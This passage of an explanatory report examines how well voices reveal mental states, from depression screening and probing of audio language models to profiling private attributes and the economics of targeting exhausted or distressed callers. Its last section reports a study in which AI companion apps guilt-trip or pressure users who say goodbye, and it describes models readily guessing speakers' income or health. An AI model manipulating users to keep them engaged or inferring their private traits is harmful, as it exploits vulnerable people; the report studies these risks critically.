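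Voice tools are less accurate than the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that is short and easy to use. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom are depressed. At the rates in Kintsugi's study, a voice tool would flag 71 of the 100 and 234 people who are not depressed, so about 23 per cent of its flags would be right. The PHQ-9 would flag 85 of the 100 and 135 others, so about 39 per cent would be right. These figures come from different studies, but the voice tool would have to improve a great deal to match the PHQ-9. A false alarm may lead only to a short conversation if a clinician follows it up, but it may leave a healthy person worried if nobody does. A false all-clear may delay help for someone who needs it.

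Voice might still be useful for following patients between appointments, with their own earlier recordings as a baseline. To find out, researchers would need to record the same people through illness and recovery, but most of the collections described here have only one session per person.

A voice tool's clearest practical advantage over a questionnaire is that it can run without asking the patient anything. BiotechHunter's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pivotal Study* explains that Kintsugi intended its device for licensed care providers, and not as a replacement for a full evaluation. But Kintsugi's model is now public, and software of this kind can analyse any recorded call. Patients could therefore be assessed for depression without knowing it, and so without the chance to refuse that a questionnaire gives them.

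## Do today's voice assistants use tone of voice at all?

Older voice assistants work from a transcript, which leaves out tone. Audio language models process the sound itself, and their answers reflect tone, though often only a little. Experiments from 2026 suggest that these models usually encode more information about tone than their answers reflect, and that modest extra training gets them to use much of it.

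### From sound to answer

Most developers build an audio language model by adding parts to a finished text model so that it can take in speech, as Cui, Li and colleagues explain in *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026). An audio encoder processes the speech first, and a projector, usually a small network, converts the encoder's output into the form in which the language model normally receives words. The language model processes this input together with any written question and produces an answer, which a speech generator may read aloud.

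Tone can get lost at any of these steps. Many developers use Whisper's encoder, which learned mainly to transcribe, so its training did little to make it preserve cues such as a tremble in the voice. The language model learned from text, so it may rely on the words even when the tone contradicts them.

Suppose a caller says "I'm fine" in a miserable voice and the model describes her as content. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, distinguish three possible explanations. The encoder may not have preserved the misery in her voice. The language model may have received that information but misclassified it, perhaps as calm. Or the model may have represented her sadness correctly internally and still answered "content". Each problem needs a different fix, but the answer alone doesn't show which one occurred.

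Researchers use probes to test whether a speech model contains information about a speaker's emotion. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label, such as "sad", from the numbers inside the model at one stage. If it can label speakers it was not trained on, the information is present at that stage. This does not show that the model uses the information.

### Four open models, stage by stage

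Peng and Nuchged's August 2026 study tests four models that anyone can download: Qwen2.5-Omni, Phi-4-multimodal, Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio. The recordings pair the same or nearly the same words with different tones, so a model cannot get the answer from the words. In one collection, 72 British speakers read sentences such as "He is on the lilo" as a statement and as a question. The other two collections, CREMA-D and VESUS, contain happy, sad, angry and neutral speech. Actors recorded all of this emotional speech, so the study does not test whether the models can detect real distress.

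Three of the models, all with Whisper-style encoders, kept information about tone through the first two steps. Probes on the projector's output picked the right emotion out of four for 69 to 92 per cent of clips. The baseline for comparison is the score of probes on an untrained copy of the same network, typically 38 to 60 per cent, rather than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Phi-4 has a different kind of encoder, and emotion probes on its projector did no better on these two collections than probes on an untrained copy. Phi-4 did keep the difference between questions and statements.

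Peng and Nuchged looked inside the language model by applying its final step, which turns numbers into words, to earlier layers. They then checked whether "angry", for example, scored higher for angry clips than for others. They tested four models on three collections, leaving out DeSTA2.5 on CREMA-D because it had trained on that collection. In eight of the remaining eleven cases, the right category was readable inside the model, with an AUC of at least 0.81 at the best layer. The three failures were Phi-4 on both emotion collections and Qwen2.5-Omni on VESUS.

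The researchers then compared the models' answers under three conditions. The model received only the transcript, or the audio, or the transcript with a written note stating the tone. If a model finds 30 per cent of the questions from the transcript, 50 per cent from the audio and 90 per cent with the note, the audio has delivered a third of the possible gain. These are the shares for each model:

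| Model | Question or statement | Emotion, CREMA-D | Emotion, VESUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36% | 48% | 24% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 31% | 23% | 16% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 30% | 92% | 43% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 0% | left out | 59% |

In seven of the eight cases where the category could be read from the model's internal states, its answers fell well short of those it gave with the written note. The exception was Audio Flamingo 3 on CREMA-D. The most striking failure was DeSTA2.5, which answered "statement" for every clip unless the note identified the clip as a question, even though its internal states separated the questions from the statements perfectly.

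The written note is a demanding standard because it gives the model the answer. People also misjudge some acted clips, so we should not expect a system relying on sound to do as well as one given the note. But this cannot explain DeSTA2.5's result, since the information was available and made no difference.

### Changing the answer from inside

A probe might detect information about tone that the model itself never uses. To test this, Peng and Nuchged averaged the model's internal state over angry clips and over neutral ones, then added some of the difference to its state while it processed a new clip. This made the matching answer more likely in all 18 combinations of model and contrast that they tried. They also replaced the state for one clip with the state from a matched clip in the opposite tone. On VESUS, all 16 of these swaps moved the answer in the expected direction.

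When choosing between angry and neutral, Qwen2.5-Omni labelled only 37 per cent of the angry CREMA-D clips as angry without a push, and all of them with a strong one. But the strong push also made it label some neutral clips as angry, so the push biased the model towards one answer without making it better at telling the two apart. The experiment shows that the internal signal can control the answer, but not how much accuracy a developer could gain by using it.

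Researchers disagree about which layers of the language model retain information about tone. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*, probed Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio for the speaker's emotion, age group and sex. Their probes did well in the first seven of 28 layers and then declined, eventually to nearly chance. Peng and Nuchged, whose models also included Qwen2.5-Omni, found the clearest signal in late layers.

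These results may conflict partly because Peng and Nuchged read the model's state just before it answered a question about tone, whereas Yang, Wang and colleagues averaged its states over the audio. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Heard but Not Heeded*, also averaged over the audio and could still identify speaking style from Qwen2.5-Omni's last layer 74 per cent of the time. Yang, Wang and colleagues trained their probes on only 100 synthetic clips per category, which may have made a faint signal hard to find.

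### Following the words

Koduru and colleagues tested how much models rely on the words when asked directly about tone. In their recordings, four speakers say the same sentences in seven styles, including sad, happy, laughing and whispering. Probes on the encoders identified the style 82 to 85 per cent of the time at best, even in Whisper, whose developers trained it only to handle words. The models' own answers were right 20 per cent of the time for Qwen2-Audio, 23 per cent for a model called Chroma and 54 per cent for Qwen2.5-Omni, compared with 14 per cent for guessing.

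Some of that gap comes from how the researchers scored the answers. They trained the probes on the seven categories, while the models had to describe the tone in their own words, and a program sorted their descriptions into those categories. For one weather forecast read in a sad voice, Qwen2.5-Omni answered "sleepy". This counted as an error, though sad and sleepy speech can both be slow and quiet. The confusion also matters for anyone hoping to tell a depressed caller from a tired one.

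Other errors had nothing to do with vocabulary. Chroma described "Go to hell!" as angry in all seven styles, including when the speaker laughed or whispered. Qwen2-Audio recognised about 1 per cent of whispers, compared with 94 per cent for Qwen2.5-Omni. Koduru and colleagues think Qwen2.5-Omni does better because training it to produce speech led it to retain information about how speech sounds. The two models have similar encoders, but they differ in more than this training, so the comparison cannot confirm the explanation.

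The same gap appears with emphasis, meaning which words a speaker stresses. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) used audiobook recordings in which software had graded the emphasis on each word at one of three levels. A probe on Qwen2-Audio's language model identified the right level for 74 per cent of words. A version of the model trained to follow instructions scored 39 per cent when given the recording and asked directly, and 43 per cent without the recording. Always choosing the most common level would have scored 48 per cent.

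This model may have failed partly because it did not understand the task. When the researchers let it answer freely on 20 sentences, it mostly repeated the words without grading them. But text models show a similar, smaller gap between what a probe can detect and what the model answers. A probe on Qwen3.8 reached 67 per cent, while the model's own answers reached 62 per cent after it had seen 500 worked examples, no better than giving each word its usual level.

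When two people read the same passage in the emphasis study, they gave a word the same level of emphasis only 64 per cent of the time. A classifier built on Whisper's encoder matched the reader whose recording it was given 80 per cent of the time and the other reader 66 per cent of the time. Models using only the text matched both readers about equally well. The text is enough to predict a typical reading, but a model needs the recording to tell how a particular person said the words.

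### Do spoken replies fit the speaker's tone?

Most of these tests ask a model to name a tone. An assistant could fail at this and still adjust its replies to the speaker's tone, as people often do without being able to say why. In *ParaS2S*, Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025) tested replies directly, using sentences that call for different responses depending on how someone says them. For example, someone who says happily that the city is planning a new mall near their house wants a cheerful reply, but someone who says it angrily does not.

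An automatic judge scored each spoken reply from 1 to 5 for both its content and its tone. The researchers built two systems for comparison. One used only a transcript of the words and scored 3.18. The other also received the correct tone as a written label and scored 4.73. Among the commercial systems, OpenAI's GPT-4o audio scored 3.40 and Google's Gemini 3.55, about 15 and 25 per cent of the way from the first comparison system's score to the second's. The commercial systems use different underlying language models from the comparison systems, so even these gains may not come entirely from the sound. Newer commercial models may do better.

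Yang, Tu and colleagues found that models often gave much the same reply to both versions of a sentence, which earned a 5 for one and a 1 for the other. A middling average can therefore come from one very high score and one very low one, and such an assistant would seem perceptive to half of its users.

Audio models also described a tone that suited the words but was not in the recording. When the researchers asked an OpenAI audio model to grade the replies, its written reasoning often relied on what the speaker had said and ignored or misdescribed how they had said it. Its grades correlated with those of human judges at 0.62, compared with 0.72 for a system that analysed the words and the tone separately.

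Ordinary demonstrations can mislead a buyer about whether an assistant uses tone of voice. If a caller says "I can't cope any more" in a breaking voice and the assistant responds with concern, the words alone would explain that response. In a fair demonstration, the speaker would say an emotionally neutral sentence in two different tones and check whether the reply changes.

### What a little training brings out

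If the information is already in the model, a developer may not need much data to train the model to use it. *SpeechSense*, a 2026 paper by Ma, Cui and King, tests this with eight attitudes: confident, nervous, warm, apathetic, passionate, impatient, sarcastic and neutral. A commercial speech generator read neutral sentences in each manner. After training on 1,522 clips, the best audio model, a version of Qwen2.5-Omni, identified the attitude correctly in 57 per cent of the test clips. The best text-only model reached 27 per cent, and guessing would give 12.5 per cent.

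Before training, all the models scored close to chance. This is little evidence of what they had already learned, because the researchers had added a new answering layer to each one, and an untrained layer gives essentially random answers.

The audio models recognised "nervous" more reliably than any other attitude, with F1 scores between 0.68 and 0.80, but all the speech was synthetic. The training and test clips used the same 30 voices from the same generator, so the models may have learned what nervousness sounds like in that generator's speech. Real nervousness may sound different, so the scores may not hold for anxious callers.

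Training can also make an assistant's replies suit the speaker better. Yang, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio on 9,000 synthetic clips. Training took about 70 minutes on two graphics processors. The share of replies that suited the speaker's emotion rose from 31 to 75 per cent for Qwen2.5-Omni and from 37 to 81 per cent for Kimi-Audio. Both models did better on age and sex, ending above 96 per cent for each.

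The same training could protect people. Before training, only 7 per cent of Qwen2.5-Omni's replies to risky questions in a child's voice, such as how many sleeping pills to take, took the speaker's age into account. Afterwards 97 per cent did, although the training data did not include these questions. The test voices came from the same speech generator as the training voices, which probably helped. In the test on the speaker's sex, Kimi-Audio's score fell from 96.5 to 68.5 per cent when the researchers used unfamiliar voices.

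Other methods need more data, though still little by the standards of the field. Cui and colleagues gave a text model the transcript, preceded by a single string of numbers summarising how the speaker sounded. After training on about 1,000 hours of audio, the language model scored 60.5 per cent on an emotion recognition test, compared with 54.8 for Qwen2.5-Omni and 61.1 for Kimi-Audio. They had also retrained Whisper to reconstruct the original sound as well as transcribe it. Without that step the score fell to 47.3 per cent, which suggests that training only on transcription does lose some information about tone. In *ParaS2S*, 20 hours of example conversations followed by automatic feedback on the model's own replies worked better than 100 hours of examples alone.

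If a model does poorly when asked how someone feels, that is therefore only weak evidence that it can't be used to find out. The company that built the assistant, or anyone who downloads an open model, can cheaply add a classifier or retrain the model. Safety tests that only ask questions would miss this. But training can't recover information that isn't in the recording. Nearly all the speech in these experiments was acted or synthetic, with a deliberate tone, and in everyday recordings tone has correlated only weakly with people's reported feelings.

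### Guessing private facts from a recording

Some models will also guess facts that the speaker never mentioned. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HearSay Benchmark*, asked 13 audio models about eight attributes, including age, weight, income, education and health. They used 22,064 clips, mostly from public lectures, and took the correct answers from speakers' official biographies and other records. The nine models they class as open identified the speaker's sex 93 per cent of the time on average, but averaged no more than 43 per cent on any other attribute.

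The researchers conclude that voices leak private information, but some of the scores seem to reflect default answers more than anything in the recordings. On health, eight of the nine open models scored between 45.7 and 49.6 per cent, as one would expect if most of them gave the same answer whatever the recording. On income, the model MERaLION was right 52 per cent of the time, one of the best results, but its answers followed nearly the same pattern when the researchers gave it empty audio.

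Qwen3-Omni-Flash is a stronger case. It judged income correctly 61 per cent of the time and education 58 per cent, and its answers changed considerably when it received real audio. Prompting it to reason step by step raised the income score by 11 points, though the same prompt made some other models worse. Qwen3-Omni-Flash may have used the accent, the recording quality or the subject of the lecture. The researchers tried to rule out the subject by giving models only the transcripts, but the models then scored below chance, perhaps because they often declined to guess.

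Earlier work is harder to interpret. *The Man Behind the Sound* (2025) examines profiling by software agents built on language models, but Wang and colleagues object that such studies used synthetic audio or television clips and had no factual records to check the guesses against.

Commercial models refused more often than open ones, though not consistently. These are the shares of questions that three of them declined to answer in *HearSay*:

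| Question about the speaker | GPT-4o-Audio | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 100% | 44% | 1% |
| Income | 94% | 61% | 46% |
| Education | 65% | 21% | 29% |
| Sex | 63% | 2% | 1% |
| Age | 26% | 8% | 0% |
| Health | 20% | 13% | 1% |

GPT-4o-Audio was the most cautious, but it refused only one in five questions about health, the attribute closest to a vulnerable state. Most of the open models rarely refused, though MiniCPM-o-2.6 refused 85 per cent of the questions about health and 96 per cent of those about income. The benchmark did not ask about mood, tiredness or stress, so these figures do not show whether the models would refuse to guess them. In *AudioTrust* (2025), another benchmark, Qwen2-Audio rarely refused questions about a speaker's age or ethnicity.

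When Wang and colleagues told six of the open models not to infer personal attributes, refusals rose from 28 to nearly 100 per cent for income but only from 15 to 44 per cent for health, and stayed below 1 per cent for the speaker's sex. Such an instruction affects only the answers. The encoder still processes the voice in the same way, and an operator who wants the information can delete the instruction or attach a probe.

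## How accurate must a reading be before someone can exploit it?

A reading that is nearly useless to a doctor, who has to be right about one patient, can still make money for a seller. The seller only needs it to pick out a group in which the state is more common than usual, because small gains add up over thousands of calls. How accurate the reading must be for each of them depends on how common the state is and how serious a mistake would be for them.

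A state's base rate is the share of people, calls or moments in which it is present. Lift is the state's rate among the cases a system flags, divided by its base rate. If 5 per cent of all callers are exhausted and 10 per cent of flagged callers are, the lift is 2.

### One detector, 100,000 calls

Suppose a call centre takes 100,000 calls, 5 per cent of them from exhausted people, and its detector is as good as the best model in the study of shift workers. Given six or seven earlier recordings of each speaker, that model caught 69 per cent of the recordings from people who had been awake for 10 hours or more. Polle and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 70.6 per cent, which implies that the model correctly classified about 72 per cent of the other recordings. These rates are generous for a call centre, which would rarely know how long a caller had been awake before each earlier call.

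| | Exhausted | Not exhausted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,450 | 26,410 | 29,860 |
| Not flagged | 1,550 | 68,590 | 70,140 |
| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

Only about 12 per cent of the flagged callers are exhausted, so a flag can't establish whether a particular caller is. But exhaustion is 2.3 times as common among them as among all callers. Among the shift workers, 67 per cent of the same model's flags were right, because 45 per cent of those recordings came from people who had been awake that long.

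A detector's likelihood ratio measures its strength separately from the base rate. It is the rate at which the detector flags people with the state divided by the rate at which it flags people without it. Here the rates are 69 and 28 per cent, so the ratio is about 2.5. A flag multiplies the odds by this ratio. The odds that a caller is exhausted start at 1 to 19, so a flag raises them to 2.5 to 19, a probability of about 12 per cent.

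Doctors have rejected much stronger tools. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) pooled 53 studies, many of which used health records. The algorithms had likelihood ratios between 6.5 and 9.9, yet only 6 to 17 per cent of the people they flagged went on to harm themselves or die by suicide. Spittal and colleagues concluded that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. They calculated that with a likelihood ratio of 10, 0.1 per cent of flags would be right in the general population, where about 1 person in 10,000 dies by suicide in a year. Among people recently discharged from hospital after self-harm, 16 per cent of whom harm themselves again within a year, 66 per cent of flags would be right.

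### The clinician's threshold and the seller's

How likely a mental state must be before it is worth acting on depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) explain this with prostate biopsies in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*. A man who would have a biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20 per cent, but not if it were lower, is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The odds of cancer at his threshold, 20 to 80, give the ratio of the two harms.

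The exhaustion detector can be scored with the same weights. If a clinic doctor also had a threshold of 20 per cent, each needless intervention would cancel a quarter of the benefit of a correct one. The 3,450 correct flags would add 3,450 points and the 26,410 false ones would subtract about 6,600, so the doctor would do better to ignore the detector. A milder response, such as asking how the caller slept, does less harm when it is unnecessary, so it has a lower threshold.

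The arithmetic is the same for someone who wants to exploit people. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, analyses fraud as a problem of false positives. A fraudster gains G from each person who falls for the scheme and loses C, mostly time, on each person who does not. If p is the chance that a given person will fall for it, approaching them pays when:

p > C / (G + C)

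For the doctor, C includes the harm that a needless intervention does to the patient. A seller who ignores the caller's interests counts only the seller's own costs, which may be a few minutes of staff time.

Suppose a seller makes $12 from each exhausted caller it pitches to and loses $1 of staff time on each of the others. Pitching to all 100,000 callers would lose $35,000. The same detector that the doctor should ignore would let the seller make about $15,000 by pitching only to flagged callers, even though nearly nine in ten of them are not exhausted.

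The detector changes the seller's best policy only if a successful pitch is worth between about 8 and 44 times the cost of a failed one. Below that range, the seller should pitch to no one, and above it, to everyone. Pitching to everyone is also best when a failed pitch costs nothing, which is how Herley explains spam. The opportunity narrows when exhausted callers are rarer. If only 1 call in 100 came from an exhausted person, a success would have to be worth about 40 times the cost of a failure to justify pitching even to flagged callers.

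These sums assume that every exhausted caller buys and nobody else does, but tired people often refuse and rested people often accept. Suppose exhausted callers accept an offer 6 per cent of the time and others 4 per cent. The flagged group would then accept 4.2 per cent of the time, against 4.1 per cent for all callers. Exhaustion would be 2.3 times as common in the flagged group as among all callers, but sales would be only 1.03 times as common. If exhausted callers accepted 20 per cent of the time and others 2 per cent, sales would be 1.4 times as common. The seller's gain therefore depends at least as much on how far exhaustion weakens people's judgement as on how well the detector works.

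A seller can also train a model directly on which callers bought something, without trying to detect exhaustion. The sales records supply the labels, so the seller needs no ratings, questionnaires or sleep logs. The model might learn to pick out tired or distressed people even if nobody intended it to.

### Faint readings

Many readings of feelings are much weaker than this detector. In the German study, in which people read set sentences aloud, tone correlated at 0.12 with how activated they felt and at 0.02 with how pleasant their feelings were. We can convert a correlation into a lift if we assume that the state and the model's score both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that the link between them is equally strong at every level. Suppose a company is looking for the most extreme 5 per cent of states and acts on the 10 per cent of moments with the highest scores.

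If 5,000 of 100,000 moments are extreme and the company picks 10,000 at random, it would find about 500 of the extreme ones. Picking by a reading that has a correlation of 0.12 with the speaker's actual state would find about 745, or 1.5 times as many as chance. A correlation of 0.02 would find about 537, or 1.07 times as many, which is too small a gain to be worth much except to a business with huge numbers of calls and hardly any costs.

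The assumption of an equally strong link could be wrong in either direction. Terror may be much easier to hear than mild unease, which would make the lift for extreme states higher than these figures. But if people at their lowest go quiet or hang up, the lift would be lower.

### What repetition adds

A company that talks to the same person often can average many weak readings. Suppose each reading has a correlation of r with the state, the state stays the same throughout, and the errors are independent, so that a mistake in one reading tells nothing about the next. With everything measured in standard deviations, each reading is r times the state plus an error with a variance of 1 − r². Averaging n readings leaves the state's part unchanged and divides the variance of the error by n. The correlation between the average and the state is therefore:

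r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)r²)

Combining 25 readings that each have a correlation of 0.12 gives a correlation of 0.6 divided by 1.16, or about 0.52. The lift in the example above would rise from 1.5 to about 4, and 20 per cent of the chosen moments would be extreme. If each reading had a correlation of 0.02, combining 25 would give only 0.10.

The formula works for a state such as depression, which may be much the same in every call for a month. It fails for a passing state such as tonight's exhaustion or panic. If a caller's state on one evening doesn't predict their state on the next, averaging readings from 25 evenings divides tonight's contribution by 25 but the spread of the average only by 5. The correlation with tonight's state then falls from 0.12 to 0.024, so the average is worse than tonight's reading alone. Most passing states carry over a little from day to day, so the real result would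 lie between these cases.

If all 25 readings came from one call, the caller's state would be nearly constant, but averaging would not remove errors caused by the phone line, background noise or a cold, because every clip would share them.

### Errors that stay with the speaker

Some errors also recur in every call. A woman with a naturally slow, quiet voice may sound tired every time. In the German recordings, Koch and colleagues found that stable differences between speakers accounted for about a third of the variation in pitch range and in the rate of voiced segments, and about two-thirds of the variation in loudness.

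If two-thirds of a reading's error were specific to the speaker in this way, a correlation of 0.12 would rise to about 0.145 after 25 readings and could never exceed 0.15, however many calls the company recorded. If only a third were, the ceiling would be about 0.20. These shares are illustrative, since the German figures describe the voice measurements and not a model's errors.

*Word-Aligned Prosody Reflects Speaker Differences More Than Depression or PTSD Severity* (Yeh, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect in practice. The researchers analysed about 13,600 daily video diaries from 219 people who had responded to the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center and who rated their post-traumatic stress symptoms on the same days. They measured pitch, pitch range, loudness and word length. When they split each person's recordings in two and averaged each half, the two averages agreed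 almost perfectly, with consistency of at least 0.975. But the averages had a correlation of at most 0.15 with symptom severity, and even that could be due to chance or to differences in pitch between men and women. Day-to-day changes in a person's speech had a correlation of at most 0.04 with that day's symptoms.

Averaging therefore made the measurements very stable for each person, but they still carried almost no information about the illness. The study does not rule out a modest correlation of around 0.2 between average voice and average symptoms. It also used only four simple measurements, and a modern speech encoder might find more.

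A personal baseline removes errors that are constant for a speaker, and for some measurements it is easy to get. In podcast recordings, Yeh, Mahapatra and colleagues found that 10 to 20 words were enough for a fairly consistent measure of a speaker's usual pitch and loudness. But subtracting a person's usual voice also removes any state that was present all along. If a man was depressed throughout the year in which a company recorded him, his baseline is a depressed voice, and his depression won't show up as a difference from it. Baselines therefore help most with passing states, and averaging helps most with lasting ones. Using both to detect a lasting state requires recordings from a time when the person was known to be well.

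### Who bears the mistakes

In the example of 100,000 calls, 26,410 people who are not exhausted receive the treatment the company intends for exhausted people. If that is a high-pressure pitch, even those who refuse the offer have to put up with it. Similarly, spammers have no reason to count the harm they do to people who never fall for spam, which Herley thinks may be many times what they gain from those who do.

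Well-meant uses have drawbacks too. A bank that postponed every large transfer by a flagged caller would protect 3,450 exhausted people and delay 26,410 others, some of whom might be paying for an urgent repair. It would also miss 1,550 exhausted callers, and staff who trusted the detector might take less care with those callers than they would without it.

These mistakes may repeatedly affect the same people. If errors were independent, a rested caller would have about 1 chance in 600 of being flagged in all of five calls. If errors depended entirely on the speaker, the chance would be 28 per cent, the same as for one call. The fatigue models were also less accurate for some groups, including women, so those groups may be misread more often.

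### Words, the hour and spending

A company that answers calls usually knows what the caller said, when they called and what they have bought before. These are often better clues than tone.

The Texas study allows the fairest comparison between tone and words because both came from the same recordings. The 88 voice measurements correlated at 0.15 with students' reports of contentment, and a text encoder applied to the transcripts correlated at 0.36. By the same calculation as before, the lift for the least contented 5 per cent of moments would be about 1.6 from tone and 2.8 from words. Koch and colleagues also found that words such as "tired" and "bored" were the strongest word-count predictor of low energy. However, the app had asked the students to describe their feelings, which favours words. Carlier and colleagues studied voice recordings that people made on their phones during daily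 life. Even the features of what people said that were significantly linked to their momentary emotions had correlations of only 0.11 to 0.25 with them.

A company can easily record the time of day when someone speaks. *The Mind After Midnight* (Tubbs, Fernandez and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence that mood is lowest and self-control weaker in the middle of the night. Most suicides in the United States happen during the day, but after adjustment for how many people are awake, the risk at 2 a.m. was 4.25 times the 24-hour average. This may be partly because distress keeps people awake, but the time could help a company find distressed people whatever the cause.

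At a psychological helpline in Hangzhou, China, women who called late at night had 5.3 times the risk of high-risk behaviour of those who called in the daytime, according to *Adult female callers' characteristics and mental health status*. But women with severe depression or suicidal thoughts were more likely to call during the day.

Spending records can reveal a lasting vulnerability. Auer and Griffiths (2022), in *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling*, studied 945 customers of a European online casino who had answered a questionnaire about problem gambling. From 30 days of account activity, a model separated problem gamblers from other customers with an AUC of 0.73. When the researchers sorted customers into five groups by behaviour, 43 per cent of the largest group were problem gamblers, compared with 26 per cent overall. Customers in that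 group usually played until their accounts were almost empty and made more deposits per session than any other group. The customers studied had chosen to visit the casino's page on responsible gambling, so the figures may not apply to others.

A company does not need a long history for this. According to the University of Sydney, models of Australian gambling customers worked about as well with 30 days of account data as with six months. Bank records show when people pay as well as how much, so spending can also be combined with time of day. The University of Oxford's *Gambling research* (2021) reports that people who spend more on gambling are more likely to spend at night.

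Likelihood ratios put these signals on one scale, although the states are different:

| Signal | State | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Voice, no earlier recordings | Awake 10 hours or more | 1.7 |
| Voice, six or seven labelled recordings | Awake 10 hours or more | 2.5 |
| Tone measurements, Texas students | Least contented 5% of moments | 1.7 |
| Words, Texas students | Least contented 5% of moments | 3.1 |
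| Casino account activity | Self-reported problem gambling | 2.1 |
| Being awake at 2 a.m. | Suicide | About 4.3 |

I calculated none of these ratios from a common test, so small differences between rows mean little.

 The two Texas rows also rest on the assumption of normal distributions.

Combining signals helps less than these ratios suggest, because the signals overlap. A tired voice is more common late at night, so a company that already knows the hour learns less from the voice. In the Texas study, adding both kinds of sound data to the words raised the correlation for contentment only from 0.36 to 0.37.

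Tone is most useful when a company lacks other signals, such as when a stranger calls for the first time, in the middle of the day, and says very little. But the company also has no baseline for that caller's voice, so its readings of tone are least accurate then.

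## Are vulnerable moments being targeted, and what does the law forbid?

A rough reading of callers' states could be profitable, but a company that can detect a weak moment may not want to exploit it, and one that wants to may not have done so. None of the best-documented cases involves a company detecting a weak moment from someone's voice and then selling to them during it. In those cases, Facebook studied when teenagers felt worthless, Meta applied to patent a device that logs moods from speech, a Hungarian bank ranked callers by emotion, and companion apps pressured people who were saying goodbye.

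### Facebook's research on teenagers' moods

In 2017 the newspaper The Australian obtained a 23-page internal Facebook document. The company confirmed that it was genuine, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report reveals Facebook document that could help advertisers target insecure kids* (2017). The document allegedly outlined how advertisers could reach users as young as 14 at "moments when young people need a confidence boost". Facebook could allegedly infer such moods from posts, pictures and other online activity, not from voice. *Facebook research targeted insecure youth, leaked documents show* (Pells, 2017) lists "defeated", "overwhelmed" and "a failure" among these feelings.

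Facebook replied that it had no tools for targeting people by their emotional state, as RNZ's *Is Facebook selling information about your mood to advertisers?* (2017) reports. In a statement quoted in IBTimes UK's *Facebook targeting 'insecure' children and young people, leaked secret document reveals*, the company said an Australian researcher had done the analysis to help marketers understand how people express themselves. It said the data were anonymous and aggregated and that nobody had used them to target adverts. It also admitted the work had apparently bypassed its review process for research on young people's emotions.

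The document and the denial could both be accurate. Advertisers may never have had an option to select insecure teenagers, but findings about a whole age group can also help them. If 16-year-olds tended to feel worst on Sunday evenings, an advertiser could buy space then without knowing anything about a particular teenager. The leak is good evidence that someone at Facebook analysed young people's moods with marketers in mind, but it is not evidence that an advertiser timed a campaign to those moods.

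### Meta's patent application

Meta, formerly Facebook, has since applied to patent a system that does use the voice. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Meta filed US application 2026/0182881 in December 2025 and that it became public on 2 July 2026. The title mentions both emotional analysis and fitness coaching, but the three independent claims, which define the broadest protection Meta seeks, cover emotional analysis without the coaching.

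Meta describes a system in which smart glasses, a phone, a watch or a home speaker records the user's speech during the day. Software transcribes the speech, and a model labels each stretch with an emotion based on the words and how they are spoken, including tone, pace, pauses and breathing (The Next Web, 2026). The system adds the time, the place and what the user was doing, then summarises the patterns over a day or a month. One sample summary begins, "You sigh most frequently before bed, and you're happiest when with friends." The system could also link moods to when the user takes medication, and could add data on eye movements, screen time and the posts the user views.

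Meta has not announced such a product, and companies often apply for patents on ideas they never build. The stated use is a wearable that adapts workouts to the user's mood, although 404 Media points out that Meta earns billions by targeting adverts with users' data. The patent application is evidence that Meta thought the idea worth protecting, but not that it plans to sell adverts this way. If Meta did build it, the log would record when and where a person tends to feel low, which is the information a seller needs to time an offer.

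### Emotion software in call centres

Härmä and colleagues reported that many call-centre systems already detect how agitated a caller is. Supervisors can use such software to monitor staff, customers or both, since a call recording contains both voices.

Budapest Bank ran software over its recorded customer calls to find keywords and estimate callers' emotional states, then used the results to decide which customers its staff should call back first. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined it 250 million forints, more than €600,000, partly because it had not properly told callers about the analysis. The bank wanted to deal with complaints and keep dissatisfied customers, which is different from exploiting them. But a sales team could use the same ranking to decide whom to pressure, and callers would have no way to know.

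### Pressure at the moment of goodbye

Companion apps, which offer users an AI friend or partner, provide the clearest evidence of manipulation in practice. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how these apps respond when a user says goodbye. An app can detect this moment without analysing the voice, because many users announce it in words. The researchers searched three collections of chatbot conversations for 60 common farewell expressions, such as "gtg" for "got to go". Between 11.5 and 23.2 per cent of conversations contained one, as did more than half of the longest conversations. The most engaged users are therefore the most likely to signal that they are about to leave.

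The researchers then tested 200 goodbyes on each of six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the app before saying goodbye. Two people checked each reply for manipulation, such as trying to make the user feel guilty or hinting that they would miss something. They found it in 59 per cent of replies from PolyBuzz, 57 per cent from Talkie, 31 per cent from Replika, 26.5 per cent from Character.ai and 13.5 per cent from Chai, an average of 37.4 per cent. They found none in replies from the sixth app, a wellness app called Flourish.

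This test measured what the apps wrote but not why they wrote it. On Character.ai, for example, users create the characters, so a clingy reply might come from how a user wrote the character or from dialogue in the model's training data. The companies do have a motive, since they earn money from adverts, subscriptions or in-app purchases. Flourish is a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time, which fits a commercial explanation, but six apps are too few to confirm it.

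To measure the effect on users, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4. Each then sent a goodbye and received one of six replies at random. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a goodbye and one of the replies, then rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The neutral reply was worded differently in the two experiments. These are the averages:

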